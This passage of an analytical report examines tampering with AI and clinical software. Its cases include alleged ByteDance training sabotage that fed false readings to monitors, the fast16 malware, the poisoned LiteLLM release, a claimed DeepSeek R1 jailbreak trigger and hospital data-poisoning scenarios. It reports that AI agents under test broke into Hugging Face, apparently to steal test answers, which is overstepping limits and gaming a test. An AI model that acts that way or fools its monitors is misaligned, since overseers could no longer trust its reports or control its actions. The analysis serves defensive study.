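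The monitors showed normal values because of the rescaling. Automatic checks looked for lists of the wrong shape, invalid numbers and sudden jumps in size. The size of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, so (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a size of 5. A size check would pass both, even if only (3, 4) had a meaning, such as "dog".

The model produced blotches of colour instead of pictures. The project's leader, Peize Sun, spent weeks adjusting the training settings and checking the storage system, which he suspected was losing data. Training recovered after he cleared the saved files, bypassed the shared disk and downloaded a fresh copy of the language model. Those steps would also have fixed a storage fault, so the recovery gave him no reason to suspect a person. The team found the altered code months later.

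In April 2024, ByteDance began putting far more resources into a video-generation project called Goku, and the colleagues say Tian then targeted it. Goku trained on about 100 machines. Each machine processed its own share of the data and regularly exchanged results with the others, so if one stopped, hundreds of GPUs had to wait for it. At first the training broke down every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find out why.

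They blamed the hardware because the faults behaved like hardware faults. One machine in a hundred would produce absurd values but work when the engineers removed it and tested it alone. A failing chip or network switch can cause this, and the colleagues say Tian's code imitated it. Parts of the code acted only on certain machines in a large job. Another part had a chance of between one in 260,000 and one in 2 million of making a machine skip an exchange of results. Testing a single machine would therefore almost never reproduce the problem.

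Other scripts allegedly hid the damage. Each step of training produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how the weights change. Engineers watch its size because a sudden jump often means that training is about to fail. One of Tian's scripts enlarged the gradient but sent a normal figure to the dashboard. Another replaced invalid numbers with zeros, so a ruined model could go on training for days. The changes were in the software installed on the machines, and according to *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous 2024 report, the system that tracks changes to the team's own code did not cover them.

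Tian also attended the daily debugging meetings, where engineers discussed what they had ruled out and what they planned to test next. His accusers believe he used this information to stay ahead of the engineers.

The search ended on 30 July, when an engineer examined the installed software on a machine that kept failing and found a change to PyTorch, a standard library for training models. The altered code divides the data among the machines. It normally starts from a fixed number, which gives each machine a different share and lets engineers repeat a run exactly. The altered version started from the time on each machine's clock instead, so the machines read some examples many times and missed others, and no two runs were alike. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had used it. Tian told his manager that he had logged in to study the code. The next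 day, the team found scripts in his personal folder that matched the faults of the previous months.

Login records and recovered scripts would be strong evidence, but the public knows of them only from the accusers. The 2024 report repeats many of the same allegations and also alleges that Tian altered the weights of colleagues' finished models. It was written anonymously, possibly by some of the same people, so it is weak corroboration. Some of Goku's breakdowns may also have been ordinary faults. Several of the alleged scripts acted at random, which would make it hard to match a breakdown to a particular script.

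Apart from the sabotage allegations, the colleagues say that when Tian demonstrated his own image model to the team, the pictures came from PixArt, a public model.

### Tian's account and the court's ruling

Tian describes much smaller-scale interference. He says that a new intern was taking other people's resources and stopping their programs, that complaints to the team's leader changed nothing, and that he had GPT write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs, which he ran by hand about five times in roughly ten days. He denies poisoning anything or harming anyone else's research, and says he was never short of GPUs. When Huxiu published its article on 15 October, he had not publicly answered the technical report.

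Tian describes a few small outages, which a job's owner can see, but his former colleagues describe silent damage to jobs that kept running, which left them looking for the cause in the wrong place for months.

Huxiu argues that Tian's stated motive does not fit the evidence, because LlamaGen ran into trouble before anyone was competing for large numbers of GPUs. But the argument assumes that Tian caused LlamaGen's trouble, which the two sides dispute. The argument also counts against ByteDance's explanation that he acted because he was unhappy about resources.

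Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives a figure of $10 million for the damage in the headline, and a rumour spread that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs. Yang reports that ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said that Tian had disrupted only research within one team, not its online services or main AI models. Huxiu, by contrast, describes Goku as a strategic project with dozens of researchers. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they suggest very different levels of harm.

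Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. iFeng says the court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the larger claim and the apology. According to iFeng, he also lost his intern's pay, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

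Tian accepts the award and says he has apologised, so the ruling settles that he did something wrong, but not whether it lasted ten days or nearly five months, since a breach of contract is consistent with either account.

If the colleagues are right, the team soon knew that something was wrong but took about four and a half months to learn that a person was causing it. The earlier calculation treated discovery as a single event, but here noticing the problem and finding its cause were separate steps.

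### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

Five weeks after the discovery at ByteDance, an engineer at a company in Beijing destroyed AI work much more visibly. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) identifies him only by his surname, Wang. His department, which made short AI dramas, had moved to a new group of servers, and the company had told staff they could no longer use the old one.

Wang logged in to the old servers anyway at about 4 p.m. on 3 September 2024. He could not find his department's folder, so he opened one that belonged to the AI games department, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the deletion.

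An engineer named Wang deliberately deleted about 89 terabytes of his company's data, including models it had developed for 3D graphics and their training data. The deletion halted all the games department's AI projects. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal in June 2026. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives his motive as freeing server space for his own use.

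The alleged sabotage at ByteDance went on about 190 times as long as the deletion before anyone identified the cause. The deletion halted projects across the whole games department, while Goku's engineers kept restarting theirs, so the sabotage was not necessarily 190 times as harmful. But unlike Goku's engineers, the games department did not have to question whether its results from the previous five months were sound.

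### fast16 and the second computer that agreed

The most striking recorded attempt to cause silent errors used fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations. It did not involve AI. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes how the malware worked in *fast16* (2026).

A carrier program spread across a Windows network by using weak administrator passwords, but avoided machines that had any of several listed security products. It could then install a second program between the disk and the rest of the system. When someone opened a targeted application, this second program altered the application's code as it loaded into memory. The file on disk did not change, so anyone who compared it with the original on a clean computer would have found no difference.

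SentinelLABS found 101 rules for altering code. Most made routine changes to how an application ran, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that rescaled numbers in three of the application's internal tables. The application would keep working but give slightly and consistently wrong answers. When the researchers searched old software for code that fitted the rules, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The best matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers used to simulate crashes, buildings and the movement of water.

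An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer, but fast16 could spread to other computers on the same network and alter the same application there in the same way. If the true answer is 100 and the altered application gives 97, both computers give 97, and their agreement makes the engineer more confident in a wrong answer. A computer that had never been on the network would give 100. A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first, which was also true of the doctor and the model in the screening example.

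Nobody has shown what harm fast16 did. SentinelLABS identifies no victim or spoiled calculation, and it had not identified all the targeted applications. It notes that public reporting has linked LS-DYNA to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. In an independent analysis, Reversemode (2026) considers it plausible that Iran was using LS-DYNA at the time. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that a state almost certainly sponsored fast16, probably the United States, for use against Iran.

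fast16 also shows how long sabotage software can sit in plain view. Its name appeared in 2017 in leaked files from the US National Security Agency, in a list that told the agency's operators which other software they might meet on a target computer. The entry for fast16 told them there was nothing to see. Someone had uploaded the carrier program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, nearly a decade before SentinelLABS described it. Only one product flagged it, with limited confidence. About 21 years passed between the writing of the malware and a public explanation of its purpose.

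### LiteLLM: a poisoned update that stole passwords

Two intrusions in 2026 put attackers in a position to tamper with widely used AI software. The first involved LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets developers connect their programs to hundreds of language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts the package's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud-computing keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Willison (2026) lists cryptocurrency wallets among the places it searched. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reports that the code also installed a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way back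 into the computer, not a trigger in a model.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for weaknesses in their software and that somebody had already compromised. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that the scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of their release process and could read the passwords for publishing new versions. They believe the attackers used a stolen password to upload the malicious versions straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's main source code, so a developer who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

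LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, gives start and end times almost three hours apart. At its usual rate, the package would have been downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes or about 395,000 times in three hours, though many users would have downloaded an older, safe version. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package during a period of more than five hours that day to check whether they had a malicious version.

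The company checked the 20 previous versions on PyPI for tampering. It recorded a hash of each one, searched it for known signs of the attack and compared its contents with the matching source code. All 20 were clean. This is good evidence because the checks examined the files that users received. They would miss malicious code that was also in the source, but the company says separately that nobody had added any there.

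LiteLLM passes questions to a language model and returns the answers, so an attacker who controls the package could change either. A hospital chatbot that used the altered package could then give wrong advice even if its model was sound. The attackers could have done this, but their code, as LiteLLM describes it, stole credentials instead.

### Hugging Face: how to show that nobody altered the models

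In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never intended to release was mainly responsible. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

The intruders got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the software that processes users' uploads. They then collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that they reached an internal database, service passwords, a small number of source-code repositories and a store of 136 keys. Security controls blocked 84 of their attempts on other stores of keys. They also gained write access to some systems, so they may have been able to change their contents as well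 as read them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It also said the company had verified that its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were clean. The second statement is stronger because verifying a package means examining it, whereas the strength of a finding of no evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

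Hugging Face published the details of its search later that month in a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had been working from a computer outside Hugging Face, and the company recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Many of their commands were encrypted. Staff used an open-weight AI model to decode most of them, then matched the agents' actions against Hugging Face's own server records.

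The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared related to the test and some search records. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had affected no other public models, datasets, apps or packages. Dubach adds that the company found no unauthorised changes to its source code, no unauthorised packages that reached users, and no writes to the database from the servers it examined.

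Two sets of logs are much stronger evidence than one, because an intruder who erased the traces on Hugging Face's servers would still have left some on the outside computer. The agents were also probably trying to pass a test, and changing public models would not have helped them. But the reconstruction includes only the actions that the company could recover, and staff could not decode every command. Dubach calls the results "bounded findings" for this reason. Both companies would also prefer a reassuring answer, although outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face. Hugging Face's statement is credible on this evidence. Comparing each public model's hash with one from before the intrusion would test it more directly.

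### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

No one has shown that either intrusion changed a model. In February 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator argued in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released the month before, had learned from public code to drop its safety restrictions. If they were right, this would be a real case of data poisoning.

Someone using the pseudonym Pliny writes jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety training. Pliny keeps a public collection of them on GitHub, covering more than 25 models. When a user mentioned Pliny's work to DeepSeek's R1 and asked it to free itself in the same way, R1 complied without searching online. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection and that Pliny's name now worked as a trigger.

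DeepSeek's training data plausibly included the collection, since developers gather a great deal of public code. But a model can recognise a name without having a backdoor. The obvious test is to give the model the same request many times, with the original name and with a different one, and compare how often it refuses. Figueroa and Pliny report no such comparison, and they present no training data or confirmation from DeepSeek.

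The missing comparison matters because R1 was extremely easy to jailbreak. Four days earlier, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described tests in which every attempt had worked. If jailbreaks succeed almost every time without a trigger, another success doesn't show that a trigger exists.

Figueroa also points to a July 2024 prediction that the effects of poison planted in public data would appear about six months later. R1 was released at about the right time, but so were many other models, and the prediction was not about any particular model.

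It is also not certain that this would count as an attack. The Stack quotes a security engineer who described Pliny's collection as jailbreaks for different models. If DeepSeek copied it along with millions of other files, R1 may have learned from instructions that Pliny wrote for people to try. Experts disagreed about how to classify a similar jailbreak by Pliny.

Other researchers, at the security company CrowdStrike, found behaviour in R1 that looks more like a trigger. Their *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This measured difference is better evidence than a single prompt, but it does not show that anyone wanted R1 to write bad code. Training a model to avoid certain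 subjects might make it worse at other tasks whenever those subjects come up.

### Theft and the sabotage that nobody records

Outsiders who broke into AI systems mostly took credentials. Whoever compromised Trivy obtained LiteLLM's publishing passwords, the malicious LiteLLM versions collected passwords from their users, and the agents at Hugging Face gathered keys while trying to reach the test answers. Wang and Tian, by contrast, were insiders, and a government probably made fast16. Banerjee and Aarne expected roughly this pattern when they left ordinary criminals off their list of likely saboteurs.

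Stolen credentials can also make tampering possible. The password taken through Trivy allowed someone to publish altered software under LiteLLM's name. A thief who only wants money may also sell the credentials to someone who wants to commit sabotage. Counting such incidents as theft is correct, but it understates how close some came to sabotage.

The records may also be misleading because successful sabotage is harder to discover. Suppose attackers commit 90 thefts and 10 acts of silent sabotage in a year, and 80% of the thefts are discovered but only 5% of the sabotage. The public would learn of 72 thefts and, on average, half an act of sabotage. Theft would appear to be 144 times as common as sabotage, when it was actually nine times as common.

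By the same reasoning, the absence of known cases is reassuring only if there are good grounds to think that sabotage is likely to be discovered. If each act of sabotage has a 5% chance of discovery and 10 have taken place, there is a 60% chance that nobody has discovered any of them. It would take about 60 acts for the chance of an empty record to fall below 5%, or five if each had a 50% chance of discovery.

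fast16 is the best evidence that discovery can be unlikely. Even after the malware was in a public collection, almost every antivirus product missed it for years, and its purpose came to light only because researchers went looking for old programs built in a particular way. The ByteDance case, if the colleagues' account is right, suggests that a much less powerful attacker can also go undetected for months. Had the sabotage stopped in June, the team might still believe that it had faulty hardware.

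Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about tampering they find. According to Huxiu, ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but made its public statement in October, when exaggerated rumours were already spreading. A company with no rumours to correct might never disclose such an incident.

Arguments from unrecorded sabotage are weak because they can support any number of attacks, including none. fast16 was designed to cause a particular kind of error in a few specialised programs, probably with a state's resources. It doesn't show that many people are doing the same to AI models. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance depended on an insider with access to colleagues' machines, and it still caused so many breakdowns that engineers eventually found it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to cause less disruption, which may also mean doing less damage, though the worked example showed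 that a small error can add up if it lasts long enough.

People can also record sabotage that never happened. Figueroa and Pliny presented their DeepSeek claim as a confirmed example of data poisoning, and anyone counting incidents from headlines would include it. Training failures, bad data and badly designed safety training can all look like an attack, especially to someone who expects one.

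## Hospital records of harm from outages and from unnoticed errors

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which deliberate tampering with clinical AI harmed a patient. Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies for their 2026 analysis of poisoned hospital AI. They cite no such case and say the attacks they describe are not documented incidents. They reviewed research papers rather than hospitals' incident reports, so they could have missed a case, and any unnoticed attack would have gone unrecorded.

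Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity incident on 2 November at a refrigeration supplier affected the systems that monitor and control cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. The incident did not involve AI, but someone who controlled such a system could in principle endanger patients by letting blood get too warm while the display showed a normal temperature.

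Hospitals have records of harm from ransomware attacks, which are deliberate but obvious, and from accidental software errors that went unnoticed for years.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The 34% to 38% rise in hospital deaths cited earlier comes from data on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Neprash and colleagues built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, 74 of which affected a total of 163 hospitals. They linked the attacks to Medicare's payment records, which show who was in hospital and who died there.

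Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere and so treat different people, which would make a comparison of all patients before and during an attack misleading. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack came to light. These patients tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so more of them die even without an attack. To allow for this, the researchers measured the same difference at similar hospitals in the same state that were not under attack.

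At the comparison hospitals, patients still in hospital on the day of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die there than patients discharged in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 4.0 points. The 1.2-point difference is a first estimate of the attack's effect. After adjusting for the patients' ages, illnesses and treatment, Neprash and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.27 points, or about one extra death for every 79 patients. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the estimate was 1.40 points.

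The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second, so the effect could be much smaller or larger than estimated. The percentage increases compare the rise with the average death rate in the whole sample, 3.6% to 3.7%, but patients still in hospital on a given day ordinarily die more often than that. Compared with their own usual death rate, the rise is probably closer to 20% or 25%, though the number of extra deaths is the same.

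An earlier version of the study gave weaker results. The rise was 0.77 points compared with unattacked hospitals, and there was a 7% chance of a difference at least that large if attacks had no effect. That version also found no increase in deaths within 30 days. During an attack, dying patients who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice might stay in hospital, which would increase deaths in hospital without increasing deaths overall. But the 30-day estimate was too imprecise to show whether this happened, since it was also consistent with a rise of about one point.

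Excluding two very large attacks lowers the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first is then no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the displaced emergency patients, had no measurable rise in deaths.

The attacked hospitals each admitted an average of about 3,300 of these Medicare patients in 2019. If each patient stayed five days, about 46 were in each hospital at any time, and an attack would cause 0.6 extra deaths among them. The earlier calculation assumed 400 such patients, so its 4 or 5 deaths apply only to a very large hospital. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* gives an earlier estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in the US from 2016 to 2021. That estimate excludes younger patients and everyone with other insurance.

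### The attack on London's blood tests

On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. Doctors could still see patients, but many could not get blood tests done or had to wait a long time for the results. The two worst-affected hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. Hospitals also ran critically short of type O blood (Cluley, 2026, *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*).

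About a year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

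Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* (Nabi, Staynings and colleagues, 2025) says that the attack killed one patient and injured 14 others. The hospital's investigation supports only the weaker claim that the delay contributed to the death. Staff recorded nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, according to Health Service Journal figures also reported in BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate harm and the rest of low harm. The 14 injuries in the paper are probably the cases of moderate harm.

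The Synnovis attack was obvious immediately, but working out whom it had affected took a long time. In June 2026, another NHS trust confirmed that the attackers had stolen its patients' data (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*). The forensic investigation had taken nearly 18 months.

### Why hospitals can keep working during an outage

Hospitals have written plans, called downtime procedures, for working without their computers. Staff record observations and prescriptions on paper, phone urgent test results to the ward, postpone treatment that can wait, and may ask ambulances to go elsewhere. Faults and planned maintenance also take computers offline, so many staff have used these procedures before.

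The procedures are much slower than normal work and can fail under pressure. Neprash and colleagues quote an employee of Universal Health Services, a US hospital chain, who said during a 2020 attack that doctors could not see patients' histories, X-rays or CT scans. In 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for. On average, though, patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by about 17% to 25% in the first week and recovered within two to three weeks.

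Staff know to use downtime procedures because an outage is obvious. A hospital could use the same procedures for a tampered model, but only after somebody found the fault.

A visible failure can still last a long time. Nabi and colleagues report that the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare caused disruption that lasted six months or longer. The company handles payments and prescription approvals for much of the US health system. Hospitals can write prescriptions on paper, but they cannot easily replace a company that thousands of providers depend on.

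### The missing breast-screening invitations

England's breast-screening programme sends more than 2.5 million invitations a year, offering women a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. In January 2018, Public Health England, the agency then responsible for the programme, found that some women had not received a final invitation. The problem appeared to have begun about nine years earlier, in 2009.

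The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced the failure to Parliament on 2 May. He said that about 450,000 women had not received an invitation and between 135 and 270 might have had their lives shortened. Two days later, Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) warned that the media were already reporting these estimates as a count of deaths.

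Officials then reduced the figures several times:

| When | Women affected | Women whose lives may have been shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 May 2018 | 450,000 | 135 to 270 |
| 4 June 2018 | 174,000 | Fewer than 75 |
| Later in 2018 | 122,000 | No new figure |
| December 2018, after an independent review | About 5,000 | 0 to 34 |

The June figures come from Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* (2018), and the National Audit Office (2019) gives the later figure of 122,000. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. review finds only 5K women missed breast screening* reports the review's count, and a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018) gives the final estimate of harm.

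The numbers fell so much mainly because the programme had no settled definition of an error. Hunt first blamed a "computer algorithm failure", and suspicion fell on software for a trial of screening at older ages. In an internal review, Public Health England instead blamed a mismatch between how the programme's written specification described age and how its computer systems defined it. Earlier attempts to correct the mismatch had failed.

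Suppose a woman had her last mammogram at 67 and a half, so her next is due at 70 and a half. If the computer stops inviting women at 70, she gets no more letters. She has missed a mammogram if the rule is that every woman should be offered one in the 36 months before her 71st birthday, but the system has worked correctly if the rule is that screening ends at 70.

The independent review traced much of the confusion to a 2013 change in the specification, which did not match how screening units were running the programme. Digital Health's *Review into breast cancer screening problems uncovers IT challenges* (2018) reports that nobody had checked whether the computer systems could deliver the new specification. According to the National Audit Office, many of the women whom officials contacted may not have been due another mammogram at all, and the answer turned on what standing the 2013 document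 had.

AOL's *Up to 75 lives believed to have been cut short* (2018) reports that Public Health England had contacted 195,565 women by the end of May. The review counted roughly 5,000 who had missed a screening, so about 39 women were contacted for each one who had, and the others were alarmed for no reason.

### The heart-risk calculator

The second English case concerned QRISK2, a formula that uses facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In May 2016, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator announced an investigation into faults in the version of the calculator built into SystmOne, a widely used record system for GPs. The calculator had been giving some estimates that were too high and others that were too low since 2009.

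Newspapers reported that as many as 300,000 patients might be affected. The regulator said the number was limited and the risk to patients was low. GPs had to recheck the scores of affected patients and decide whether to change their treatment.

Since 2014, English guidance has told doctors to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 10%. If the calculator showed 8% for patients whose true risk was 12%, their doctors would reasonably not offer the drug. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 120 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the error would have caused about 30 patients to have one, but doctors could not tell which patients they were.

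A formula can also cause harm for a long time when doctors know exactly how it works. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of a standard estimate of kidney function that adjusted for race. It delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. Doctors were using the formula as its designers intended, so this was neither a software fault nor an attack.

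### How closely accidents resemble an attack

The two English cases show that wrong outputs can persist in routine care for seven or nine years, even in software with explicit rules that a programmer can read. These errors probably lasted longer than most, because an error that somebody fixes after a week rarely becomes a national scandal. We therefore cannot estimate the typical delay from these cases.

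These cases also show how difficult it can be to find the people affected. Public Health England had a national record of the women it had invited. GPs could recalculate a QRISK2 score if they still had the information used to calculate it. A hospital whose scan-reading model had been tampered with would need the old scans, a record of which model version read each one, and a trustworthy way to read them again.

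Ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years. The screening error, the most prominent silent error described here, did less total harm if the final estimate of 0 to 34 shortened lives is right. But it was a single event, while the ransomware deaths came from 74 attacks, an average of less than one death per attack. The comparison is very rough because the populations and methods differ, though it fits the pattern in the scan example.

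An attacker could cause much more harm per patient than the screening error did. The women had typically received several earlier invitations and missed only the last one because of the error. An attacker could choose patients for whom a single wrong result would be much more dangerous.

Concealment would also make the investigation harder. The officials who found the screening problem may have been confused about the specification, but nobody was falsifying their records. At ByteDance, by contrast, Tian's accusers say his code sent false readings to the team's monitors. An attacker who still had access might also undo a repair.

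An accidental error is in some ways harder to find than an attack. The screening software was the authorised version, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. A hash check can reveal a change that an attacker makes to a model after its release.

### Eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues try to estimate what deliberate data poisoning would do in health care. They describe eight attacks, most of them by insiders who can add or alter training data as part of their ordinary work. For each attack, they estimate how long it would take to discover and rate their confidence in the scenario.

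| Target | Effect | Estimated time to discovery | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia detector | Misses disease in certain groups | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises doctors | Biased drug recommendations | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Favours certain providers | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
| Cancer classifier trained by several hospitals | Misclassifies rare cancers | More than a year | Medium |
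| AI that writes medical notes, misled by fake patients | False records enter the training data of other clinical AI | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Favours certain transplant centres or groups | 3 to 5 years | Low |
| Triage during a crisis | Gives certain groups lower priority | More than a year | Low |
| Commercial model that many hospitals adapt | Affects 50 to 200 institutions | More than a year | Medium |

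The researchers acknowledge that the times are expert judgements. They gave none of the eight scenarios a high confidence rating, which they reserve for those with direct support from experiments relevant to health care. Their overall estimate of the time to discovery also varies within the article: commonly 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in another passage, and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion.

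The reasons given for expecting long delays are more useful than the numbers. US hospitals perform only about 40,000 transplants a year, and survival takes years to measure, so a small bias in allocation would be slow to detect. After a crisis, people might blame unfair triage on the pressure of the moment. If hundreds of hospitals use the same altered model, each might see only a few odd cases and have no reason to discuss them with the others. These arguments make delays of a year or more believable, but they don't show how common such delays would be.

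The claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, however large the dataset, also goes beyond the evidence. Abtahi and colleagues support it with a table of six kinds of AI system. The evidence for five of them comes from general laboratory tests or simulations. The evidence for the sixth, medical imaging AI, includes "some medical imaging datasets", but the main paper they cite for it, *BadNets*, tested handwritten digits and traffic signs. Abtahi and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a type of image model that researchers introduced two years later. A supplement lists more studies, which may provide better support.

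The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data comes from Souly and colleagues, whose language models learned to write gibberish after a trigger. Abtahi and colleagues extend this result to scans. They explain that a model usually sees its training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern. But the model sees each correct image just as often, so repetition alone cannot explain why a larger dataset would not dilute the poison.

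Small poisoning attacks on hospital AI are still plausible, and the experiments on medical language models show that false training data can do damage. But a hospital should not treat 100 to 500 as a measured threshold for its own systems.

### Do privacy rules make tampering harder to find?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that patient privacy laws can also protect attackers. Finding a group of fake patients, for instance, might require comparing visits and medical histories across many people and several hospitals. The US health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's GDPR restrict how organisations use such records. A hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify the analysis, but be unable to get that evidence without it.

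In federated learning, several hospitals train a model together without sharing their patients' data. Each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. If one hospital submits a harmful change, the others cannot inspect the records behind it. The method protects patients' privacy but makes it harder to find out which hospital caused the problem.

Abtahi and colleagues answer much of this objection themselves. Both laws allow some uses of patient data for health care operations or legitimate security purposes, and the researchers call the remaining difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Hospitals may avoid large-scale analysis even where the law allows it, because they fear breaking the rules. If so, clearer guidance could help without weakening privacy law.

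Nabi and colleagues argue instead that health regulation in most countries concentrates on confidentiality and gives too little attention to integrity and availability. On this view, regulators could demand better integrity checks while keeping existing protections for patients' data.

The breast-screening case also suggests that privacy law does not have to prevent a large investigation. Public Health England used national health records to revise its estimates and contacted nearly 200,000 women within a month of the announcement. But it already knew there was a problem, and it ran a national programme with central records. Separate hospitals investigating an attack they only suspected would find it harder to justify pooling their data and to do so quickly.

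## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

Most clinical AI advises a doctor, who makes the decision. How well this protects patients from a tampered model depends on how often doctors recognise wrong advice and overrule it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Medical researchers measure it by giving doctors wrong advice, using either planted errors or a model's own mistakes. Either kind of error looks the same to the doctor as the output of a tampered model.

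### Biased models and false suggestions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased ones. The Hospitalist reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. About half the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

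Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model and its explanations than without AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023). Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

A model can therefore mislead doctors about some patients and still improve their overall results. Suppose an attacker biases the advice for only 5% of patients. If the effects match those in the trial, doctors' accuracy falls by 11.3 percentage points for those patients and rises by 4.4 for the rest, an overall gain of about 3.6 points compared with working without AI. A hospital that compared its doctors' accuracy before and after installing the model would probably conclude that the model was helping.

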